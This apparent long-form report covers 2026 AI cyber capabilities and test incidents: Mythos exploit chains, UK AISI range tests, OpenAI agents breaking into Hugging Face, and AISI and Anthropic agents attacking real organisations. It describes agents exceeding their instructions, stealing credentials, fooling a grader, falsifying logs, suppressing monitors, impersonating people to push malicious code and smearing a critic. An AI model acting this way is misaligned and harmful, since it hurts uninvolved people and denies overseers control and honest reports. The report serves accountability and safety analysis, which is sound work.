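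The researchers did report a complete attack on another occasion. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to gain control of the core of the operating system. People had worked with the model to extend its original exploit that far. Anthropic published no details because the flaws were still unfixed.

In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to combine flaws had worried them most in internal testing. The model could turn individual flaws into useful pieces of an attack and join those pieces into a complete chain. Such a chain is the technical part of the attack path that critics of the labs' warnings keep asking for, but it doesn't show how the attacker would reach the target or whether anyone would notice.

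### Fingerprints of undisclosed flaws

Carlini and colleagues admitted that withholding details made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic commitments, which let someone keep a document secret now and prove later that they already had it.

The method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a very different one. For example, a woman might say on Monday that she knows who will win Saturday's election. She puts the name in a file with a page of random words, publishes the file's hash that day, and publishes the file itself on Sunday. Anyone can then run the file through the function, and if the result matches Monday's hash, she wrote down the name before the vote. The random words stop people from finding the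 name early by hashing each candidate's name.

Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file, so the flaw stays secret. It also isn't feasible to make two different files with the same string, which stops Anthropic from replacing a weak report with a better one later. Anthropic used a version of SHA-3, a standard function, that produces 56 characters. Finding two files with the same string by brute force would take about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, attempts.

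The post contains at least 15 of these strings, for findings including browser attacks, ways to gain administrator rights on Linux and weaknesses in encryption software. Anthropic promised to replace each string with the matching document once the maintainers had dealt with the flaw, and no later than 135 days after reporting it to them. Documents for flaws reported by 7 April were therefore due by 20 August.

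Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden files behind the commitments "could be empty". Once Anthropic releases a file, experts can judge whether the flaw is real, and the hash shows that Anthropic had the report in April. The hash doesn't show whether Mythos Preview wrote the report, how many attempts the model needed, or whether a person helped. Anthropic also chose which findings to commit to, and those 15 are a tiny share of several thousand. The hashes do make bluffing harder, because anyone who kept a list would notice if a document were missing after the deadline.

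### The British government's tests

The most informative outside test came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

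Claude Mythos had little advantage on easier tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that it solved more than 85% of the institute's "apprentice" tasks, about the same as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The difference was clearer in a long attack. The institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts and about 18 in the seven that failed. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

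With only 10 attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% (95% confidence interval). Even so, they show that the model could complete the whole task without a person choosing the next step.

The network was easier to attack than many real ones. The institute gave the model access to it at the start, no defenders were watching, and it lacked much of the usual security software. The model was also not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm, so the test leaves out the risk of detection, which mattered in the hospital example. The institute's staff concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access, but they could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

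The test may also have understated the model's ability. The institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at the limit. An attacker with more money could let the model run longer.

Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, where the goal is to attack industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office computers before reaching that equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls.

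In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be partly luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' abilities at such work were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend. These two results may reflect a new trend or a single jump.

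The May figures also describe an older model, since by June Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited version for the public. The spring results should therefore be read as a minimum for what the best models can do today. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using the two new models, which also cut off the British institute. British testers kept access to Mythos Preview, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

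### Whether other models can do the same

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to withdraw that order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons, but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many said they regularly used other models for security work, including ones that anyone can download. The signatories had a reason to play down the danger because they wanted access back, but they also know the work well and praised the model's usefulness in the same letter.

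The FreeBSD flaw allows a more direct comparison. Carlini and colleagues report that an independent security company got the older model, Opus 4.6, to write an exploit for it, but people had to guide the model. Writing an exploit for a flaw that someone has already pointed out is a much smaller task than finding the flaw among hundreds of files, so a fair attempt to reproduce Anthropic's result would have to include the search.

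If other models can do most of what Mythos Preview does, Anthropic has a weaker claim to have built something exceptional. The warning would lose little force, because attackers would already have alternatives and restricting one model would protect fewer people.

### Senator Warner's statement about classified systems

The most dramatic claim about Mythos came from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who told a hearing on 11 June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner said his source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defence force.

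Warner made the remark at the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), a hearing on innovation and affordability. Some retellings misplace it, including Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, which refers to a hearing of the Intelligence Committee, where a senator might have been questioning Rudd himself. The Banking Committee's page for the hearing has no transcript, but it lists the four witnesses, who came from a technology trade association, two conservative think tanks and AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry. None represented the NSA, Cyber Command or Anthropic, so none could officially confirm the claim.

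Warner was also arguing that the government should require tests of powerful models before their release. In the longest version of his remarks, in Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America*, he says "thank God it was Anthropic" and warns against relying on a less ethical chief executive to test models voluntarily. The short, alarming version of Rudd's report helped his argument more than a careful one would have.

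The Economist quoted Warner, and within days people on social media were claiming that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* corrected the claim. The NSA had reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own networks, and nobody had broken in from outside. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be "a mistake to read that literally" and regretted leaving out caveats. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", but he was inferring this without a published account of the test.

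Later in June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account. According to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, the official confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly sensitive systems and that it had identified flaws within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

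The two accounts differ on whether Mythos broke into the systems or only found flaws in them. Both could be true if Mythos found the flaws in hours and broke in later, or if it exploited some systems quickly and not others. Rudd may also have said "found ways into" and Warner remembered it as "broke into", but nobody outside a small group can tell which explanation is right.

Several other things are missing from Warner's statement:

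- **The systems.** "Almost all of our classified systems" would be an enormous number to test in hours. IBTimes UK paraphrased the claim as nearly every system the model was tested against, which could mean a dozen.
- **The starting point.** The government generally keeps classified networks off the public internet, so the testers presumably gave the model a connection or a place inside. An outside attacker would first have to get that far.
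- **The defenders.** Warner did not say whether anyone was watching for the attack or allowed to stop it.
- **The people.** He did not say how much the NSA's own hackers, who are among the best in the world, helped the model.
- **The meaning of "broke into".** It might mean full control of a system, or access to one unimportant account.

According to Virtual Uncle's article, the NSA used replicas of its networks. That would be a sensible way to run such a test, but the article cites no source for the claim.

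In May, Representative Jim Himes told Defense One that agencies across the government "should be looking at these capabilities". His remark supports testing but does not corroborate Rudd's reported result.

In IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), the security consultancy's experts suggest that fast results could come from old and custom-built systems that are hard to modernise, where AI can speed up the search for flaws. Classified networks may have many of these systems, because officials rely on isolation to protect them and are slow to change software that works. If so, the test was alarming for the US government but is weaker evidence of how Mythos would perform against a well-maintained, monitored network.

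The official's version fits what outsiders have been able to check. Repairs to OpenBSD, FreeBSD and FFmpeg show that the model found real flaws, and the British tests show that it could carry out a long attack on an undefended network. Warner's version goes well beyond that evidence and rests on his recollection of what a general told him. The NSA could settle much of the matter without revealing any flaws by publishing how many systems it tested, what access the model had at the start, and whether anyone tried to stop it.

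## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers without being told to. By contrast, people chose the targets in the spying campaigns, and the British institute tested Mythos on simulated networks. Much of the alarm that autumn, including Amodei's forecast about swarms, is based on the Hugging Face break-in.

Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR have each published an account of the break-in. Hugging Face had its own server records, and OpenAI had the agents' records, many of which METR's investigators read at OpenAI's offices. The accounts largely agree on what the agents did but differ somewhat on why they did it.

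### The test and the safeguards OpenAI left off

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. To prove it has succeeded, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent was instructed to use one particular flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure.

Some of the tasks are probably impossible, because the flaw is real but can't be used to reach the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of them. OpenAI found that 198 of the tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

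About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the research model "pre-release", but a week later it said it had never intended to release the model.

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with dangerous hacking, which is reasonable in a test of how well a model can hack. But the test also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviews that restrain the versions OpenAI sells. OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons as it works, though it already did so in much of its other work. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted its security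 team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI meant the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. But they could all install software through the same package service, which OpenAI ran internally.

### From a message board to Hugging Face's servers

On 8 July some agents began using the package service to leave notes for others. METR traced the main message board to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Within six hours 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages, and by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

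Within about four hours, according to METR, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. They could have submitted the flags and received full marks. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flags. The agents spent the following days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

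On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and posted them on the board. The next morning agents used a flaw in Hugging Face's software to read private files, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been active on the board for several hours.

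According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers. The agents gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. Hugging Face later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

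The attack weakened partly by chance. Many of the agents stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and all eleven that METR ranked as the main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff investigating the intrusion first gave the attack records to commercial AI models, whose safety filters rejected the records because they looked like an attack. The staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

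OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The companies had identified the same stolen credentials from separate records, a kind of match missing from the public evidence about the 2025 spying campaign.

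### What sharing did to the odds

The message board matters because it changes the odds of completing an attack. Suppose an attack has five steps and an agent has a 1% chance of working out each one. A single agent completes all five with probability 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that any of them finishes is only about one in 14 million.

If the agents share every discovery, only one of them needs to solve each step. The chance of passing a step is then 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999, and the chance of completing all five is about 99.6%.

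The 1% figure is invented, and the real agents were less independent than this, since most were copies of one model. But METR found that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. This weakens an attack-path argument that treats each agent as a separate attacker.

### What the agents were after

In July OpenAI said that the agents had wanted the test's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. It used an AI model to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one. The model classified 97 agents as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It classified the grader as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records as the main motive for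 about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

Either way, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, so the dispute has little bearing on how dangerous they were. More troubling, the model detected a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure in 66 of the 100 agents. OpenAI also found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access that might help the group.

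Amodei's phrase "a fanatically devoted collective" has some basis. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, and others pressed them to go through with them. But many of the volunteers had already concluded they could not pass. One agent removed one of its own experiments minutes before submitting because the risk to its result seemed too high. Some agents ignored requests to pause and got in one another's way.

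Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. A few refused, including one that called the attack malicious. Another agent vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering. The same group of agents was using stolen credentials. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

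The agents also learned to falsify the record of the commands they ran. METR found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all from small trials. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic grader, and METR found only rare, weak signs that they were trying to hide from people.

### What METR could see and what it could not establish

METR's team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them the message board's contents and the transcripts, including the chains of thought, and they questioned nine of its researchers. They estimate that their data covers a little over 90% of what the agents on the board did between 7 and 13 July.

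The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI set the dates and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says the report notes every omission that is important to its conclusions. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

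No one could read that much text in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read it. It made mistakes, and they caught some of them late. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of messages and agents are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of the agents' motives.

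The agreement did not cover several of the most important questions. The investigators did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not assess OpenAI's security or its response.

### The 19 July episode and other cases

After losing access to Hugging Face, agents turned back to OpenAI's network. On 19 July some of them took control of a machine in its research environment through a publicly known flaw. In a separate run the same day, agents based on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. This gave agents access to a cluster of research machines and the credentials for several internal systems. OpenAI found no effect on customers. An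 alert that day finally led it to stop the tests.

METR did not investigate this episode, so the public has only OpenAI's account. If that account is correct, shutting down one set of agents did not end the problem, because a different model could use what those agents had left behind.

Much less is known about the other cases. Ortutay mentions that OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which agents used a public wiki as a message board. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that an agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints. Reuters could not establish a link to the July attack.

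### The case for negligence

Guerrero-Saade's charge of negligence gets much of its support from OpenAI's own technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the signs that the company had missed:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or monitoring found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know how significant the message board was |
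| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | A crash of the package service, which agents had taken over | Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July |

The entry for 27 June is the most damaging. The staff who investigated that alert found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. These staff therefore knew the essential facts two weeks before the attack, but the people who later decided to restart did not.

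Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, pointed to a related mistake. He thought OpenAI had judged the model's intent once, at the start, when it should have reassessed the risk each time the agents gained a new ability (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*).

Misra called the sandboxes "extremely lax". In OpenAI's defence, its agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. Willison (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog, which makes the package service, has since listed eight numbered flaws and credited OpenAI with finding them. Still, a company that tests whether a model can find unknown flaws should expect it to find some. The sandbox also depended heavily on one shared service that did not keep its users apart. On 19 July, agents used a flaw that was already public, so OpenAI could not claim to have been surprised.

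Misra also said that the agents communicated "because they were rewarded for communicating with each other". OpenAI's review of its training records largely supports this. During training, agents had occasionally improvised ways to contact one another, and the training had reinforced this. The training had also rewarded cheating. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score.

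His broader claim, that the agents did as they were trained, is only partly true. They did what their training rewarded, but not what OpenAI intended or what the instructions allowed. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Similarly, paying bank staff for every new account may lead them to invent customers, even though nobody told them to commit fraud.

### The case for taking it as a warning

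Others read the same facts as a warning. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, yet they found one another, divided up the work and attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test, often after noting that they had no permission. No person planned any of it. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, writing in a personal capacity after the investigation, called it "a major warning shot", a phrase OpenAI also used, and said it might be the last.

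Even if negligence allowed the break-in, it still matters how dangerous the agents were. *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026) presents the attack as predictable. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks it reveals a blind spot in AI policy. An accident that people foresaw can be evidence both of carelessness and of a danger that will grow.

The two sides disagree on one factual question: whether ordinary controls would be enough. The results of OpenAI's later experiments support the engineers' view. When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI ran these experiments itself, knowing what had gone wrong, and a hundredfold drop is less reassuring when there are so many agents. As a rough calculation, it would have cut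 July's 700 attackers to seven, and a single agent was enough to start the main message board.

Monitoring may not stay reliable either. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If that becomes common, adding more monitors of the same kind will help less than the July case suggests. That would be a reason to keep the controls on separate machines that the agents cannot reach, which is still an engineering measure.

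They also disagree about how capable the agents were. Guerrero-Saade denies that a super-capable AI carried out the attack. The agents found new flaws in two companies' software and used them against live systems, which few human intruders could do so quickly. But the agents also spent days on a problem that they could have solved by submitting an answer they already had. It seems wrong to call them super-capable, but also wrong to suggest that they were weak and got in only because security was poor.

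The remaining disagreement is over what "rogue" means. The agents plainly went rogue in the sense of acting without authorisation, and Misra's explanation of why they did so doesn't change that. There is little evidence that they went rogue in the stronger sense of having purposes of their own, since nearly everything they did can be traced to the test. They came closest to an exception when they collected credentials for the group.

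### The objection to human-sounding language

News organisations quickly adopted the stronger-sounding word "rogue". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the word to OpenAI, although the company's written statement of 21 July does not contain it. OpenAI was less careful with its wording in August, when it wrote of an agent that "forgot its initial qualms".

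Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues that phrases such as "going rogue" make AI systems harder to control. Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, quotes him as saying that the agents in a case involving Anthropic's models "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That would not be true of OpenAI's agents, whose instructions ruled out what they did. Seth's point about control is stronger, because someone who thinks of an agent as disobedient may try to improve its character when it would be quicker to disconnect it from the network.

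Months before the attack, Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, described a "shell game" in which designers, deployers, business clients and users can each blame someone else. Ahmed adds that talk of autonomous agents suits the companies because it makes human responsibility seem to disappear.

Responsibility is easier to assign in the Hugging Face case than in most, since OpenAI built the models, trained them and ran the test. A determined lawyer could still blame JFrog's and Hugging Face's flaws, the users who left credentials online and the researchers who wrote impossible tasks. Describing the agents as the culprits adds another party to blame, although agents cannot pay damages.

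The reply is that a system can be dangerous without intending anything. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials whether or not the models intended anything.

Describing the agents as having goals can also help people predict their behaviour. Someone who knew that the agents were "trying" to learn about the grader could have guessed where they would look next, and that one of the main organisers would drop the attack when Hugging Face turned out to have no connection to the test. Both would have been harder to predict without such words. People go wrong when they move from saying that an agent acted as if it wanted something to crediting it with loyalty, excitement or malice. Readers of the transcripts can easily make this mistake, because the models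 learned to write from human text and their reasoning is full of exclamations. METR made the problem worse by relying on an AI model that showed sympathy for the agents it studied.

### Outside checks and the California lawsuit

Within three days of OpenAI's first statement, outsiders were asking for evidence. Forlini (2026) reported their demands in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, and ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* describes a similar demand from the victim.

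Critics of the labs got more evidence about this attack than they usually get. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, and skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes its count of about 17,600 recovered actions. The security company HiddenLayer examined more than 500 files that the agents had left in public places. Its report, *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, concludes that the agents' apparent goal was to get the solution to the test, not to commit sabotage. HiddenLayer sells AI security, but it didn't need OpenAI's permission to examine those files. Even outsiders who distrust OpenAI can therefore be confident that the attack happened and have a rough idea of how far it went.

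Only OpenAI held the transcripts of the agents' reasoning, but it gave METR access to them. Most of the labs' warnings come without such access for outsiders, and even METR wanted more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for inquiries lasting weeks or months, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies work. In a comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, on the forum LessWrong, one reader blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the kind of access that American plane-crash investigators have without needing an invitation from the airline.

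On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI worked "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". This resembles the negligence reading, but the lawsuit claims unfair business practices and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI both endangered people and misled them about its safety.

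The complaint also often describes models in the human terms that Seth and Crawford dislike. Bonta writes of models that "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive their monitors, but he still holds the company responsible for all of it, so such language evidently doesn't have to excuse anyone.

Its most striking allegation is that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. How serious this is depends on what counts as losing control, because an agent opening one forbidden web page might count as one incident, and so might the attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents. Neither a court nor OpenAI has published the list, so the number remains an allegation.

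Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. He also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which could cost the company far more.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri pointed to the reports and safeguards the company had produced since July. He told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

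## Unauthorised actions reported by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic

Like OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic lost control of agents during tests. By the time California sued, both had disclosed that their agents had acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI's agents had to find new software flaws to reach the internet, but most of the AISI and Anthropic agents already had a connection, which AISI had provided on purpose and Anthropic by mistake.

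### AISI's test in July 2026

AISI was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff ran the exercises 122 times with seven models. They later found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
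| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore took unauthorised actions in 21% of its runs, but this figure is a poor estimate of how often a fresh copy of the model would do so. The runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, inviting other agents to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents did. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent's sustained effort.

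In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. SC Media (2026), citing Reuters, names the project as myNetwork and credits a warning from Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. The agent then used a false account to try to discredit Demir.

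AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone, nor had it told them to leave strangers alone. Its staff had been unsure whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the exercise look impossible to solve within its rules, similar to the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test. The mistake cannot fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some broke the rules even when they had what they needed for the intended solution.

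AISI's security team noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring of AISI's systems flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But nobody had been watching the exercise itself, and the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July.

AISI still can't say how far the agent treated these people as real in its reasoning. Lying to someone it believed was a character in an exercise would be much less troubling than knowingly lying to a volunteer programmer, although Demir and the maintainer had to deal with the same messages either way.

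### Criticism of AISI

Willison (2026) wrote that AISI, a government body that exists to find dangers in AI, had "accidentally attacked other companies while running an evaluation" of agents with the safety filters off.

The timing strengthens the criticism, because AISI's agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July, after OpenAI had announced its agents' attack on Hugging Face (21 July) and Anthropic had stopped all its own hacking tests (23 July). AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

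AISI argues that it has to measure what a model can do in the hands of a capable attacker, who would have internet access and no filters. It adds that such settings were common among evaluators and that the agents needed to download tools. The argument for testing without filters is as sound as it was in OpenAI's test, but the argument for internet access is weaker, because testers can allow downloads from a few approved addresses and block everything else. AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. Its staff must now justify internet access each time they grant it.

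Part of AISI's account has outside support. Demir had warned the maintainer before AISI disclosed anything, and AISI reports that GitHub confirmed breaches of its terms of service.

Some security specialists, more interested in the maintainer's position than in AISI's, warned about approval processes that depend on one person's judgement (Mitchell, 2026, *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*). AISI shares this concern and says that in several cases only human vigilance separated failure from success.

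### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

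All six runs used exercises from Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test its models. Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the runs. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company's web address, and the model attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model's reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but this did not make it stop.

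Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new software for malware, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.

The third model, an internal research version of Claude, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

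Anthropic initially blamed its test setup more than the models. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took a similar view. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar (2026) had described the Hugging Face attack as mainly a failure of containment, and he drew the same lesson from Anthropic's cases.

### Anthropic's second explanation

On 9 September Anthropic (2026) withdrew part of its first account. It had relied too heavily, it wrote, on what Claude said it believed.

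To test that belief, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI run after editing the evidence it had seen. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, though it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the original evidence, without the rest of the run, the copies were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, which the company calls "biased reasoning". It also found "recklessness", a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

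The research model's decision to stop now looks less encouraging, because the model usually continued the attack in Anthropic's reruns. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July.

In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Because the test was a simulation, any model that called it a simulation was correct, and the percentages may not apply to the real internet.

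McKerchar's point about containment still holds, since none of the models could have attacked anyone from a sealed environment. But the findings weaken the excuse that the models had been misinformed. They are more credible because Anthropic was correcting an account that had been too favourable to its product. On the other hand, the company cited the incidents in support of slowing AI development, and Amodei called for a slowdown three days later. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, but outsiders can't repeat the experiments without its help. The company has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks of access, compared with the six days METR's team spent at OpenAI.

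In August, before METR's inquiry began, Anthropic's staff were gathering transcripts for it when they found a set that the July search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. SecurityWeek reports that the model treated its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in 1%. Anthropic considers this case less worrying than the others because the model repeatedly tried to abandon the task. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

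### The October report and the false police tip

A month later Anthropic disclosed another group of cases, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four kinds. Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than those it had reported in the summer.

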